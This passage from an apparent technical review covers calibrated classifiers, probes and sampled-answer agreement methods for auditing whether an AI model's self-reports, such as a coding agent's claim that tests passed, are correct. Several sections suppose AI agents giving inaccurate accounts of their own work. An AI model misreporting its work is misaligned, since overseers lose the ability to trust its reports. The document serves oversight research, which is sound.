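where $d$ is a meaningful distance between inputs and $L_1$ and $L_2$ are positive constants. The lower bound rules out collapse, and the upper bound stops trivial changes to the input from moving the representation too far.

The method relies on residual blocks, each of which adds a correction $g(x)$ to its input $x$. If $g$ changes by at most $\alpha$ times the distance between two inputs, with $\alpha < 1$, then by the triangle inequality the block's outputs are between $1-\alpha$ and $1+\alpha$ times as far apart as its inputs. After $B$ blocks, the outputs are between $(1-\alpha)^B$ and $(1+\alpha)^B$ times as far apart as the original inputs.

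To limit $\alpha$, SNGP controls each weight matrix's *spectral norm*, the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. Training works as follows:

1. At each step, estimate the spectral norm of every hidden weight matrix.
2. If it exceeds a chosen bound $c$, multiply the matrix by $c$ divided by its norm.
3. Pass the final representation through fixed random cosine functions, $\cos(Wh + b)$. The dot product of two lists of these features approximates the squared exponential kernel.
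4. Train the output weights together with the rest of the network by ordinary gradient descent.
5. In the final pass through the data, compute the covariance of the output weights with the Laplace approximation.

For a new case, the network runs once and returns a latent mean and variance, which the earlier formula turns into a score. *Rethinking Approximate Gaussian Inference in Classification* (Mucsányi, Da Costa and Hennig, 2025) extends that formula to many classes, but the original is enough for deciding whether a report is right or wrong.

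The guarantee is weak in a deep network. With 12 blocks and $\alpha = 0.5$, two cases could end up 4,096 times closer together than they started. A much smaller $\alpha$ would preserve distances better, but Liu and colleagues warn that an overly strict bound pushes the network towards leaving its inputs unchanged, so it learns less. They conclude that a network cannot strictly preserve distances when its representation has fewer dimensions than the input, and that doing so is probably undesirable anyway. They therefore tune $c$ on validation data.

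It also matters which distance is preserved. For text, Liu and colleagues want $d$ to measure differences in meaning, but spectral normalisation acts on the numbers that enter the network. Even a perfect measure of meaning might not be enough for self-reports, because "the tests passed" means the same thing whether it is true or false.

The random features add a separate error. With 1,024 features, the output layer has only 1,024 weights. Suppose the prior variance is 1, the fitted probabilities are near 0.5, and the classifier is trained on 5,000 labelled reports that the exact kernel would treat as unrelated. Those reports determine all the weights fairly well, so even for a new report unrelated to any of them, the latent variance falls to less than half its prior value, whereas an exact Gaussian process would leave it at 1. An auditor with a few thousand labels can avoid this error by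 using the exact kernel.

SNGP doesn't remove the difficulty of choosing kernel settings either. Liu and colleagues choose the kernel's variance on held-out data, because large networks overfit their training data. In *Flexible Spectral-Normalized Neural Gaussian Process for Dynamic Aperture Prediction*, El-Bachir, Van der Veken and colleagues (2026) consider manual tuning a practical drawback and use the marginal likelihood instead. They report well-calibrated predictions of which particles stay in a simulated accelerator beam. But their method also fits the network's weights by marginal likelihood, which is risky for the reasons given in the previous section.

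### How well it detects unfamiliar cases

Liu and colleagues tested the two parts of SNGP separately. In one experiment they used CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, with photographs of house numbers as the unfamiliar cases. In another, they fine-tuned BERT to recognise requests for 150 services and used requests for anything else as the unfamiliar cases. In the table, AUROC measures how well low confidence identifies the unfamiliar cases.

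| Method | CIFAR-10 ECE | CIFAR-10 AUROC | BERT ECE | BERT AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 0.028 | 0.946 | 0.024 | 0.897 |
| Spectral normalisation only | 0.027 | 0.945 | 0.037 | 0.922 |
| Gaussian process layer only | 0.017 | 0.964 | 0.075 | 0.941 |
| Both (SNGP) | 0.017 | 0.960 | 0.014 | 0.969 |
| Ensemble of ten plain networks | 0.011 | 0.947 | 0.013 | 0.964 |

On the pictures, the Gaussian process layer produced nearly all the improvement. On the text, the two changes worked much better together, and the Gaussian process layer alone tripled the calibration error. The text result is more relevant to self-reports, but it comes from one task and a model that is small by current standards.

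A newer benchmark is much less favourable. In *probly*, Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026) compared more than 20 methods under common protocols on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, a large set of photographs in 1,000 classes. In the table, "selective accuracy" is a model's average accuracy as it withholds a growing share of its least certain answers. The other columns give the AUROC for detecting unfamiliar images that are similar to the training images (near) or very different from them (far).

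| Data | Method | Selective accuracy | Near | Far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Plain network | 0.927 | 0.777 | 0.779 |
| ImageNet | SNGP | 0.892 | 0.752 | 0.767 |
| ImageNet | Ensemble | 0.935 | 0.783 | 0.820 |
| CIFAR-10 | Plain network | 0.993 | 0.872 | 0.912 |
| CIFAR-10 | SNGP | 0.991 | 0.847 | 0.884 |
| CIFAR-10 | Ensemble | 0.997 | 0.901 | 0.928 |

SNGP was worse than the plain network on every measure. Hofman and colleagues also used SNGP to choose which CIFAR-10 images to label next, a natural use for latent variance. Its accuracy averaged 73.9% over the rounds of labelling, compared with 79.4% for a plain network given randomly chosen images.

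The two sets of results aren't directly comparable. Liu and colleagues used a larger network for CIFAR-10 and detected unfamiliar images by low confidence, while Hofman and colleagues used an estimate of epistemic uncertainty. For ImageNet, Hofman and colleagues started from a network that had already been trained without the constraint. That can't explain their CIFAR-10 result, because they trained those networks from scratch. They also set the spectral-norm bound at 6, but the distance guarantee requires $\alpha$ to be below 1. For ImageNet they scaled the random projection by 0.05, which is equivalent to a length scale of 20 instead of 1. These choices may have been reasonable, but they show that the method works only if many settings are right.

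Gillis and Trappenberg describe SNGP as one of the strongest single-model methods and say it matches ensembles at detecting unfamiliar cases. They also cite a warning that such uncertainty estimates are sensitive to architecture and training. Given the newer benchmark, that warning seems more important than the overall ranking.

Detection also depends on how different the unfamiliar cases are from the training data. In *Uncertainty-Aware Image Classification in Biomedical Imaging Using Spectral-Normalized Neural Gaussian Processes*, Meleti and Nirschl (2026) trained networks from scratch on microscope images. After training on white blood cells, SNGP detected images from six other data sets with AUROCs between 0.97 and 1.00. The plain network's AUROCs ranged from 0.39 to 0.96. Its worst result was on heart tissue, where it was usually more confident than on blood cells.

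Meleti and Nirschl also trained SNGP on amyloid plaques, a sign of Alzheimer's disease, and tested it on another plaque data set with the same class labels. The AUROC was 0.448, slightly worse than chance and no better than the plain network's 0.464. They argue that these images are inherently hard to tell apart. Failing to flag them does no harm if the classifier is still accurate on the second set, but the AUROC doesn't measure that accuracy. Changes in self-reports may often be this subtle, for example when a coding agent writes the same kinds of summary about an unfamiliar codebase.

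### Finished language models

A developer can't add spectral normalisation to a trained language model without training it further. If one of its weight matrices had a spectral norm of 20 and the chosen bound were 6, rescaling would multiply that matrix's output by 0.3, but later layers were trained on the original values. Even if further training restored the model's performance, the auditor would be examining a different model from the one that wrote the labelled reports.

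Muñoz, Huertas-García and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Transformer Models for Dark-Pattern Detection*, point out that the complexity of pretrained language models makes their internal components hard to modify. They therefore put SNGP only in the final classification head of models including BERT, Llama 2 and Mistral, and trained them to recognise manipulative text on websites. They report that this maintained classification performance. But a new head can only respond to distances in the representation it receives, so it can't restore a distinction that earlier layers have lost. Without constraints on those layers, the distance guarantee doesn't apply.

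On a frozen model, SNGP is therefore little more than an approximation to the proposed Gaussian process classifier. Both share a limitation noted by Gillis and Trappenberg, which is that methods that confine uncertainty to the last layer ignore uncertainty about the representation itself.

Premise 4 therefore needs a separate test for each model, layer and kernel. An auditor could run one with labelled reports from several kinds of task:

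1. Leave out one kind of task completely, such as database work, and train the classifier on the others.
2. Compute the latent variance for new reports on the familiar tasks, and find the level that only 5% of them exceed.
3. Find the share of database reports above that level. If it is also about 5%, the variance gives no warning that the task is new.
4. Check the calibration of the database reports below that level, because users would trust those scores.
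5. Repeat with each kind of task left out in turn.

Suppose 80 of 100 database reports exceed the level, and the other 20 have an average score of 0.90. If 18 of those 20 are right, their accuracy matches their scores, as it should if the variance identifies unfamiliar reports, though 20 reports are too few to be sure. If only 12 are right, the classifier has treated unfamiliar reports as familiar. The auditor should also test small changes, such as a new codebase in a familiar programming language, because a kernel that easily detects a new kind of task may still miss them.

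## Classifiers that read a network's activations

Some of the earliest tests of a Gaussian process classifier on frozen activations used image networks. In 2023, Wang and colleagues proposed the Gaussian process probe as a linear probe that also measures its own uncertainty. Later work on language models mostly uses ordinary probes, so the evidence for the proposed check on self-reports has to come from both the image-network tests and the language-model work.

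### Gaussian process probes

Written out in full, the probe's cosine kernel is

$$k(a, a') = c\,\frac{a \cdot a' + 1}{\sqrt{\bigl(\lVert a\rVert^2 + 1\bigr)\bigl(\lVert a'\rVert^2 + 1\bigr)}}, \qquad c = \ln\!\left(1 + \frac{1}{\epsilon}\right),$$

where $\epsilon$ is the setting of the Beta prior. The published formula leaves out the squares on the two lengths. Without them, $k(a, a)$ equals $c$ only for vectors of length 0 or 1, and a vector of length 10 gets a prior variance 9.2 times too large. The paper requires every case to have the prior variance $c$, so the squares clearly belong there. An auditor who recomputes scores should check which version the software uses.

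For each new case, the probe returns three numbers. The *judged probability* is the score. *Alea* is the average entropy of the label. It ranges from 0 when the label is certain to 0.69 when both labels are equally likely. *Episteme* is the negative entropy of the distribution of possible probabilities, so it is meant to be higher when the probe has more evidence.

Wang and colleagues illustrate these measures with olives. Only about 60% of people say that an olive is a fruit, and the probe gave a 57% probability that it is, with an episteme of 2.3. The example given for "blicket", an invented category, is an olive in a martini glass. The probe gave a 91% probability that an olive on a tree is a blicket, but with an episteme of only 0.49, which means that this estimate has much less evidence behind it than the 57%.

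Episteme can be misleading when the prior is wide. Here are the three measures for a latent mean of 0:

| Latent variance | Judged probability | Alea | Episteme |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.68 | 1.14 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.33 |
| 25 | 0.50 | 0.24 | 1.21 |

Episteme correctly falls from the first row to the second, where the evidence is weaker. But it is higher at a variance of 25 than at 0.1, because at 25 nearly all the possible probabilities are close to 0 or 1, and a distribution concentrated at two points has low entropy. Alea is also low at 25, even though the label is unknown. With the prior used in the main experiments, the latent variance starts at 4.8 and the problem hardly arises. To detect unfamiliar inputs, Wang and colleagues used the latent variance itself, which they found less sensitive to the prior.

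The main experiments used 3D Shapes, a set of computer-generated pictures of a coloured object in a room. Three networks were trained on different combinations of colour, shape and size, then each was probed for colours and for shapes and sizes. The Gaussian process probe ranked images about as well as an ordinary linear probe, and both needed as few as 10 labelled images for the colours.

In the more interesting experiment, Wang and colleagues randomly changed a chosen share of the positive labels to negative, so that the true probability of a positive label was 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%. They compared their Gaussian process probe with an ensemble of 100 logistic regressions, each trained on a bootstrap sample (the same number of cases, drawn with replacement). When the true probability was 50%, the ensemble gave about half of the images a probability above 0.8 and most of the rest a probability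 below 0.2. With enough labels, the probe's probabilities centred on 0.5.

The likely reason is that a linear classifier with more dimensions than labels can usually fit even random labels perfectly. Each bootstrap sample contains about 63% of the distinct cases, so the 100 regressions fit much of the same noise and agree with each other. The experiment is good evidence against using their agreement to measure confidence, but weaker evidence against a single logistic regression with a strong penalty on its weights, which could also avoid fitting the noise.

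The Beta(0.1, 0.1) prior in these experiments would be a poor choice for self-reports. Each label counted as five observations, so after one positive label, the exact Beta calculation gives an identical case a 98% probability (5.1/5.2) of being positive. That may be reasonable for judging whether a picture shows a cube, but one correct report is weak evidence that 98% of similar reports are correct.

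Wang and colleagues also tested whether the latent variance could identify unfamiliar inputs. They used 3D Shapes and ten pairs of animal categories from ImageNet, such as cats and dogs. The probe did about as well as the best alternative on each task, but the unfamiliar inputs were images of random noise, which look nothing like photographs. A probe trained on cats and dogs could pass this test and still fail to flag a fox as unfamiliar. For self-reports, the unfamiliar cases will usually be ordinary text about a new kind of task.

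### The Bayesian Linear Lens

Dakhmouche, Letellier and Gorji (2025), in *Can Linear Probes Measure LLM Uncertainty?*, applied Bayesian regression to four language models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Their method, the *Bayesian Linear Lens*, works on multiple-choice questions:

1. Record the activations at every layer while the model answers, and separate the right answers from the wrong ones.
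2. For each group, fit Bayesian linear regressions that use one layer's activations to predict the change to the next layer. The marginal likelihood sets the width of the prior and the amount of noise.
3. For a new answer, compute how probable its activations are under the "right" regressions and under the "wrong" ones, and take the logarithm of the ratio.
4. Keep the 100 most informative ratios, and train a logistic regression on them to predict whether the answer is correct.

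They fitted the Bayesian regressions on nearly 100,000 questions from the training set of MMLU, the predecessor of MMLU-Pro. They then trained the final classifier on four fifths of about 14,000 test questions and tested it on the remaining fifth, rotating which fifth was held out. The table gives AUROCs for the version that uses the ratio and the activations at the answer. Every method except the first also uses the probability the model gave its chosen option.

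| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Ministral-8B | SmolLM3-3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own option probability | 0.8089 | 0.6498 | 0.7905 | 0.7430 |
| Raw activations | 0.8112 | 0.8289 | 0.7947 | 0.7694 |
| Bayesian regression | 0.8119 | 0.8291 | 0.7948 | 0.7700 |
| Ordinary regression | 0.8124 | 0.8297 | 0.7943 | 0.7723 |

Using activations helped a lot for Qwen, but the Bayesian step added almost nothing. Its largest gain over raw activations was 0.0007, less than the variation between test folds, and ordinary regression did better for three of the four models. This is unsurprising because, with so many labels, the data outweigh any reasonable prior. A comparison with 200 labels would be a better test of how much the Bayesian method helps an auditor.

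Isotonic regression, a simple recalibration method, also reduced the ECE of Qwen's own option probability from 0.258 to 0.013, lower than any activation method achieved for that model. However, it can't improve the poor ranking, so many right and wrong answers are still mixed together.

Dakhmouche and colleagues then tested open-ended trivia questions from TriviaQA. Each model wrote an answer and judged whether it was correct, while a classifier read the model's activations. The classifier's AUROCs were between 0.87 and 0.90, compared with 0.79 to 0.84 for the best alternative on each model. But to save computing time, they used an ordinary sparse probe here instead of the Bayesian regressions. The paper's largest improvement over strong alternatives therefore supports reading activations but doesn't show that Bayesian methods help.

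### What the Gaussian process adds to logistic regression

A Bayesian linear model is a Gaussian process with a linear kernel, as mentioned earlier, and a short calculation shows why. Suppose $f(x) = w \cdot x$, and the weights have independent Gaussian priors with variance $\tau^2$. The values of $f$ at any list of cases are weighted sums of the same Gaussian variables, so they have a joint Gaussian distribution. Their covariance is

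$$E[f(x)f(x')] = \sum_{i,j} x_i x'_j\,E[w_i w_j] = \tau^2\,x \cdot x',$$

because $E[w_i w_j]$ is $\tau^2$ when $i = j$ and zero otherwise. The regressions in the Bayesian Linear Lens are therefore Gaussian processes, but they predict activations. An ordinary logistic regression predicts correctness at the end, so the final score comes without a latent variance.

For a classifier with the logistic link, the log posterior of the weights is

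$$\log p(w \mid y) = \sum_{i=1}^n \log s(y_i\,w \cdot x_i) - \frac{\lVert w\rVert^2}{2\tau^2} + \text{constant}.$$

Maximising this is the same as fitting a logistic regression with the most common penalty, which is on the squared weights. If $\tau^2$ matches the penalty, a Gaussian process classifier with a linear kernel and the Laplace approximation has the same latent mean as the logistic regression, and the two classifiers agree on which side of 50% each report falls.

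The Gaussian process adds a latent variance, which moves uncertain scores towards 50% and can change their order. Suppose one report has a latent mean of 2 and a variance of 0.5, and another has a mean of 2.2 and a variance of 6. Logistic regression scores them 0.88 and 0.90. The Gaussian process scores them 0.86 and 0.77, so the first report, which has more evidence behind it, now ranks higher. If all reports had a similar variance, the order would barely change, and recalibrating the logistic regression would give much the same scores.

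With few labels, a Gaussian process classifier may often remain uncertain about familiar reports as well as unfamiliar ones. With a linear kernel, labels reduce uncertainty only in the directions that the training vectors span. If 300 labelled vectors point in random directions in 4,096 dimensions, their span contains about 7% of a new vector's squared length on average, so at least 93% of the prior variance remains for a typical new report. Real activations vary mainly in fewer directions, so the labels should cover more of the variation, but an auditor has to measure how much.

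*Correctness Is a Direction* (Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2026) also suggests that the choice of linear method matters little. Its method subtracts the average activation vector of wrong answers from that of right ones, using 50 labelled questions. A logistic regression trained on the same questions came within 2.1 percentage points of this method's accuracy in every test.

A non-linear kernel could help further, but the results for other non-linear probes are mixed. *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (2026) found that small neural networks beat every linear probe on TriviaQA, in all three models and at every layer. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026), neural networks added little or nothing when predicting whether a model would succeed under standard conditions. They raised the AUROC for GPT-OSS-20B from 0.64 to 0.76 in one test with long reasoning,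 but were worse than linear probes at predicting the model's success rate. None of these experiments fits a Gaussian process with a non-linear kernel to correctness labels, so its advantage over logistic regression is unproven.

### Ordinary probes for correctness

Much of this work started in 2022 with P(IK), a language model's estimate of the probability that it knows the answer to a question. Kadavath and colleagues trained the entire model to produce this estimate, rather than training a probe on a frozen network. P(IK) was well calibrated on new trivia questions, and it responded to information in the prompt. For an obscure question about a state's rodeo hall of fame, it rose from 18% to 78% when they added an encyclopedia article containing the answer, although they had never trained the model on questions with articles.

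Later studies usually freeze the model and train only the probe. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) used 444 programming problems, labeled by whether the model's code passed unit tests. A linear probe on the last token of the prompt predicted whether the first attempt would pass, with an AUROC of 0.881. Prompt length alone gave 0.657, so part of the signal is that some problems look harder. A probe that runs before the model writes anything also can't distinguish a good attempt from a bad one at the same problem.

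Probes can also check an agent's actions before they take effect. In *MICE for CATs*, Subramani, Eisner and colleagues (2025) studied *tool calls*, the commands a language model writes for other software to execute. They worked out what the model would have written if it had stopped at each earlier layer, and measured how similar each result was to the actual command. A logistic regression or random forest (an average of many decision trees) then combined these similarities with the model's own probability for the command.

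The classifiers were trained on 1,500 labelled commands from three Llama models. Their calibration errors were between 0.025 and 0.050, compared with 0.18 to 0.31 for the model's own probability. Recalibrating that probability without using other layers reduced the error just as much. The features from other layers helped most in deciding which commands to execute when mistakes have serious consequences, and the random forest did best at this.

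With 150 or fewer labels, smoothing the model's own probability worked best, but with 300 the random forest did better. These features would suit a Gaussian process better than raw activations do, because there are only about 30 of them. Subramani and colleagues tried another kernel method, the support vector machine, but did not report the results.

### How probes do on new tasks

A probe's performance can fall sharply when the task changes. Kadavath and colleagues trained one version of P(IK) only on trivia and another on trivia, arithmetic, LAMBADA and Python programming. They tested both versions on these tasks and on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that neither had been trained on.

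| Test task | AUROC, trivia only | AUROC, four tasks | Brier score, trivia only | Brier score, four tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 | 0.194 | 0.042 |
| LAMBADA | 0.606 | 0.853 | 0.431 | 0.108 |
| Python programming | 0.687 | 0.881 | 0.164 | 0.109 |
| GSM8K | 0.624 | 0.752 | 0.200 | 0.121 |

The version trained on trivia ranked arithmetic questions very well, but its probabilities were badly wrong. Platt scaling with a few labels might fix them. On LAMBADA, it ranked questions poorly, and its Brier score was worse than the 0.25 it would get by always predicting 50%. Training on more tasks improved every result, including those for GSM8K.

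Calibration can worsen on a new task even when the format stays the same. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ProbPlug*, trained a small network on the activations of Qwen3-8B to predict whether that model's yes-or-no answers about spam messages were right. The ECE was 0.013 on spam and between 0.04 and 0.16 on four other tasks, which covered sentiment and toxic comments. Reading ten tokens instead of one helped slightly on spam but lowered performance on a new task, probably because the extra tokens contained details specific to spam.

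*Language Models Know More Than They Show* (Orgad, Toker and colleagues, 2025) concluded that probes trained to detect errors generalise only across tasks that need the same skill. Armstrong and colleagues offer a geometric explanation. They compared the directions that separate right from wrong answers on general science questions, high-school biology questions and TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. In two of three models, these directions were nearly at right angles to one another (every pairwise cosine was below 0.15 in absolute value).

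A probe's direction strongly affects how well it separates right answers from wrong ones. For example, suppose the average activations for right and wrong answers on a new task are two standard deviations apart along the best direction, and the noise is equal in all directions. A probe using the best direction has an AUROC of 0.92. A probe whose direction has a cosine similarity of 0.15 with the best one separates the averages by only 0.3 standard deviations and has an AUROC of 0.58.

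Classifiers sometimes transfer to new data. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes on trivia questions, using models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. The probes also predicted success on other sets of knowledge questions, and did better than the models' stated confidence. This is consistent with what Orgad and colleagues found, since recalling different facts may count as one skill. Subramani and colleagues tested classifiers for tool calls by leaving each of 50 tools out of the training data in turn. The classifiers lost their advantage on unseen tools, but still did about as well as recalibrated probabilities that had used data from every tool.

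Capable models may get nearly all the available questions right, which leaves few wrong answers for a probe to learn from. In *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models*, Hager, Zeng and Andrews (2026) deliberately weakened three models by either switching off random parts of the network (*dropout*) or training it to forget easy questions (*unlearning*). They then trained probes on the weakened models' activations for easy questions and applied them to the original models on hard ones.

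Without dropout, the probes could be extremely overconfident. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, Llama-3.1-8B was right 25% of the time, and a probe reading its activations before the answer had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.728. Dropout reduced this to 0.275. Across 12 combinations of model, test set and reading position, dropout improved the Brier score in 11, but AUROC fell in 6, so the gain was mostly in calibration.

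The resulting scores were still poor. Only 2 of the 12 combinations had any probe with a better Brier score than a constant forecast equal to the model's accuracy on the test. Calculating that constant requires labels for hard questions, which Hager and colleagues assumed nobody had. But if an auditor can get even a hundred such labels, the labels may be more useful than this technique.

A Gaussian process classifier could in principle do better here, because it returns to its prior when activations are unfamiliar, but hard questions don't always produce unfamiliar activations. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2026) describe a type of false answer whose activations largely overlap with those of true ones. They argue that internal states mainly reflect the recall of knowledge, whether or not the output is true. The classifier would give many of these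 false answers a high score and a low variance.

### Access to activations

An outside auditor can read the activations of a model with downloadable weights, but companies that sell access to closed models rarely provide activations. Wang and colleagues, in their work on Gaussian process probes, and Subramani and colleagues both acknowledge this limitation. Training a probe on a closed model usually requires the developer's cooperation.

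When a closed model's activations are unavailable, a classifier can read another model's instead. Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty Estimation and Quantification for LLMs*, give the closed model's question and answer to an open model and train a classifier on the open model's activations. The labels still mark whether the closed model's answers were right. An auditor can do all of this without the developer's help and can recompute every score.

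In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict from the question whether a model would answer correctly. On standard tests, probes on the model's own activations did no better than probes on another model's. The researchers suggest this is because models tend to get the same questions right, so a probe could do well by measuring how hard a question is for models in general.

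The remaining risk is in questions where the models differ. Kadavath and colleagues compared two 12-billion-parameter models on trivia questions that only one of them answered correctly. One model's P(IK) averaged 46% on the questions only it got right and 41% on those only the other got right. The other model's averages were 48% and 41%. So P(IK) contained a little information specific to each model. An auditor using a substitute model would probably lose little overall accuracy, but could miss a fault that only the closed model has. To check a coding agent's claim that the tests passed, the substitute would also need the command log.

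An auditor can check whether the activation vectors a developer provides are genuine by choosing recorded cases at random and watching the developer rerun them through the model. If 5% of the vectors in a large set are false, checking 59 gives a 95% chance of finding at least one. Small numerical differences between computers are normal, so the auditor and developer must agree in advance on how closely the vectors have to match. The auditor also needs to be sure that the model on the developer's machine is the one customers use.

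## Classifiers that read agreement among sampled answers

An auditor without access to a model's activations can still ask it the same question many times and see whether the answers agree. The answers can differ because a language model normally picks each token at random, according to the probabilities the model assigns. The model is more likely to be right if 19 of 20 answers name the same city than if the 20 answers name eight different cities.

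In *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in LVLMs with Semantic Gaussian Processes*, Hoche, Bursuc and colleagues (2025) trained a Gaussian process classifier on this kind of agreement, a method they call Semantic Gaussian Process Uncertainty (SGPU). LVLMs are large vision-language models, which answer questions about images. The study is a fairly direct test of the proposal because the classifier learns from correctness labels and returns a probability. The classifier also needs only the text of the answers.

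### From answers to eigenvalues

SGPU scores the answers to a question in five steps:

1. Sample 20 answers from the model.
2. Turn each answer into a vector of length 1 with a separate *sentence encoder*, a small network that gives similar vectors to sentences with similar meanings.
3. Put the dot product of every pair of vectors into a 20 × 20 matrix, the *Gram matrix*.
4. Compute the matrix's 20 eigenvalues and sort them from largest to smallest.
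5. Give these 20 numbers to a Gaussian process classifier with a Matérn kernel. Its training cases are other questions, each with a label for whether most of the 20 answers were right.

With a perfect encoder, the eigenvalues would simply count the answers with each meaning. Suppose 10 of 15 answers are "Paris" and 5 are "Rome", in various wordings. A perfect encoder would give two answers a similarity of 1 if they mean the same and 0 if they don't, so the Gram matrix would be

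$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} J_{10} & 0 \\ 0 & J_5 \end{pmatrix},$$

where $J_n$ is an $n \times n$ block of ones. Take the vector with a 1 for every "Paris" answer and a 0 for every "Rome" answer. Multiplying it by $\Sigma$ gives 10 times the same vector, so 10 is an eigenvalue. The corresponding vector for "Rome" gives 5, and the other 13 eigenvalues are zero.

Real encoders only approximate this. In a pilot study, Hoche and colleagues took 100 questions about images and had a model write 10 paraphrases of the right answer and 5 of a different answer to each. They then computed the eigenvalues from the sentence encoder's vectors and from the model's own hidden states, using the layer that came closest to the ideal:

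| Source of the vectors | Largest eigenvalue | Second largest | Sum of the other 13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect encoder | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| Sentence encoder | 8.41 | 3.96 | 2.63 |
| Hidden states | 11.73 | 1.85 | 1.42 |

The sentence encoder seems mostly to give paraphrases too low a similarity, while the hidden states seem to give different answers too high a one. If paraphrases had a similarity of 0.8 and different answers had 0, the eigenvalues would be 8.2 and 4.2, close to the sentence encoder's results. Similarities of about 0.9 for paraphrases and 0.6 for different answers would give 11.7 and 2.0, close to the hidden-state results. The hidden-state error is worse for an auditor because it makes a model that contradicts itself look consistent.

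Hoche and colleagues also prove that no eigenvalue can differ from its ideal value by more than $\sqrt{N(N-1)}$ times the largest error in any similarity, where $N$ is the number of answers. The sentence encoder's largest error averaged 0.49 in the pilot, so the bound is about 7.1. This is too loose to guarantee much when the ideal values are 10 and 5, which is one reason to learn from labels how the eigenvalues relate to correctness.

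These inputs suit a Gaussian process much better than raw activations do. Each is only 20 numbers that add up to 20, so the distances between inputs don't become nearly equal, as they can in 4,096 dimensions. With a perfect encoder, there would be only 627 possible inputs, one for each set of group sizes that 20 answers can form, and a few hundred labels could cover the common ones.

### Semantic entropy and kernel language entropy

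The standard measure of agreement is *semantic entropy*, which Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced in *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023). Their method samples several answers, sorts them into groups with the same meaning, and computes

$$H = -\sum_k p_k \ln p_k,$$

where $p_k$ is the probability of group $k$. Another language model does the sorting, and puts two answers in the same group if each one entails the other. An auditor who can't see token probabilities can use the share of answers in each group as $p_k$. The entropy is 0 if all the answers mean the same and 0.64 for the 10–5 split.

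The entailment test can separate answers that mean the same thing. In an example that Hoche and colleagues reprint, it treated two sentences about mitochondria supplying energy to cells as different in meaning, although a sentence encoder gave them a similarity of 0.974. If the test wrongly splits 20 matching answers into two equal groups, the entropy rises from 0 to 0.69.

*Kernel Language Entropy* (2024), by Nikitin, Kossen and colleagues, uses degrees of similarity between answers instead of sharp groups. It builds a kernel matrix from these similarities, scales the matrix's eigenvalues to add up to one, and computes their entropy. For a perfect 10–5 split, the entropy is again 0.64. But small errors in similarity can change it a lot. For the sentence encoder's average eigenvalues in the pilot, the same formula gives about 1.4, if the 13 small eigenvalues are equal.

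Even with perfect similarities, entropy can rank cases badly. When 20 answers split 10–10, the entropy is 0.69. When 16 agree and the other 4 all differ from them and from each other, the entropy is 0.78, so this set is rated more uncertain, even though as many as 16 of its answers could be right, compared with at most 10 in the even split. SGPU uses all the eigenvalues, so it can learn from labels which pattern is safer.

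### How well it works

Hoche and colleagues tested SGPU on questions about images, image classification and text questions, using models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The table gives averages over models and data sets:

| Method | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.755 | 0.200 |
| Kernel language entropy | 0.765 | 0.206 |
| Predictive entropy (from token probabilities) | 0.751 | 0.133 |
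| SAPLMA (a classifier trained on activations) | 0.761 | 0.200 |
| SGPU, trained on pooled data | 0.766 | 0.155 |
| SGPU, trained separately for each model and data set | 0.788 | 0.115 |

SGPU had the best average on both measures, but its lead in ranking was small. Its AUROC was 0.023 higher than that of kernel language entropy, which did better for one of the four vision-language models. The 95% intervals for SGPU on single data sets mostly extend 0.01 to 0.05 on either side of the estimate. Hoche and colleagues caution against calling the differences statistically significant without paired comparisons.

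The calibration result doesn't show that SGPU would still be ahead if an auditor recalibrated semantic entropy well. Entropies aren't probabilities, so the researchers used separate validation data to fit a mapping from each method's scores to confidence. With enough labels, isotonic regression should remove most of the calibration error, as it did for Qwen in the experiments with the Bayesian Linear Lens. An ECE of 0.200 after fitting suggests that the mapping was too simple or that the validation data differed from the test data.

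SGPU's average error of 0.115 is also large, so an auditor who wants to act on scores above 0.9 would need to recalibrate SGPU first.

The best method also depended on the task. On questions about radiology images, SAPLMA had a higher AUROC than SGPU for all four vision-language models (0.72 to 0.82, compared with 0.70 to 0.77). On VizWiz, a set of photographs and questions from blind people, SGPU had the higher AUROC for all four, by 0.04 to 0.16. Agreement is therefore not a complete substitute for activations when both are available.

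SGPU needs quite a few sampled answers per question but not many labels. On one data set, its AUROC rose from 0.811 with 5 answers per question to 0.836 with 10 and 0.842 with 15, then stopped improving. Hoche and colleagues report that the method performs well with only 200 labelled sets of answers, although most of their data sets had thousands available for training.

The method also takes a lot of compute because it requires generating 20 answers instead of one, which could make it impractical for a coding task that takes an hour. Computing a score from the finished answers took about 0.7 to 1 second, roughly the same as semantic entropy and less than half as long as kernel language entropy.

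### What the Gaussian process contributes

The choice of kernel made little difference to the ranking. For one model on VizWiz, the researchers tried 14 combinations of kernel and settings, and the AUROC stayed between 0.810 and 0.819. The ECE ranged from 0.295 to 0.330 and was highest with the default kernel. The full results list an ECE of 0.061 for the same model and data set, so the labels or the data split probably changed between versions of the paper.

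None of the rival methods trains a simpler classifier on the same eigenvalues. SGPU's lead could therefore come from the Gaussian process, from the eigenvalues, or just from having labels. The obvious baselines to add are logistic regression on the 20 eigenvalues and isotonic regression on the largest eigenvalue alone. The rival methods also don't include the models' stated confidence, so we don't know whether SGPU beats the self-report it would be checking.

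Hoche and colleagues use the Gaussian process's own uncertainty, which a logistic regression wouldn't normally supply, to reject doubtful scores. If $p$ is the score and $\sigma$ its predicted standard deviation, they call a case unsafe when

$$p - \tfrac{\sigma}{2} \;\le\; 0.5 \;\le\; p + \tfrac{\sigma}{2}.$$

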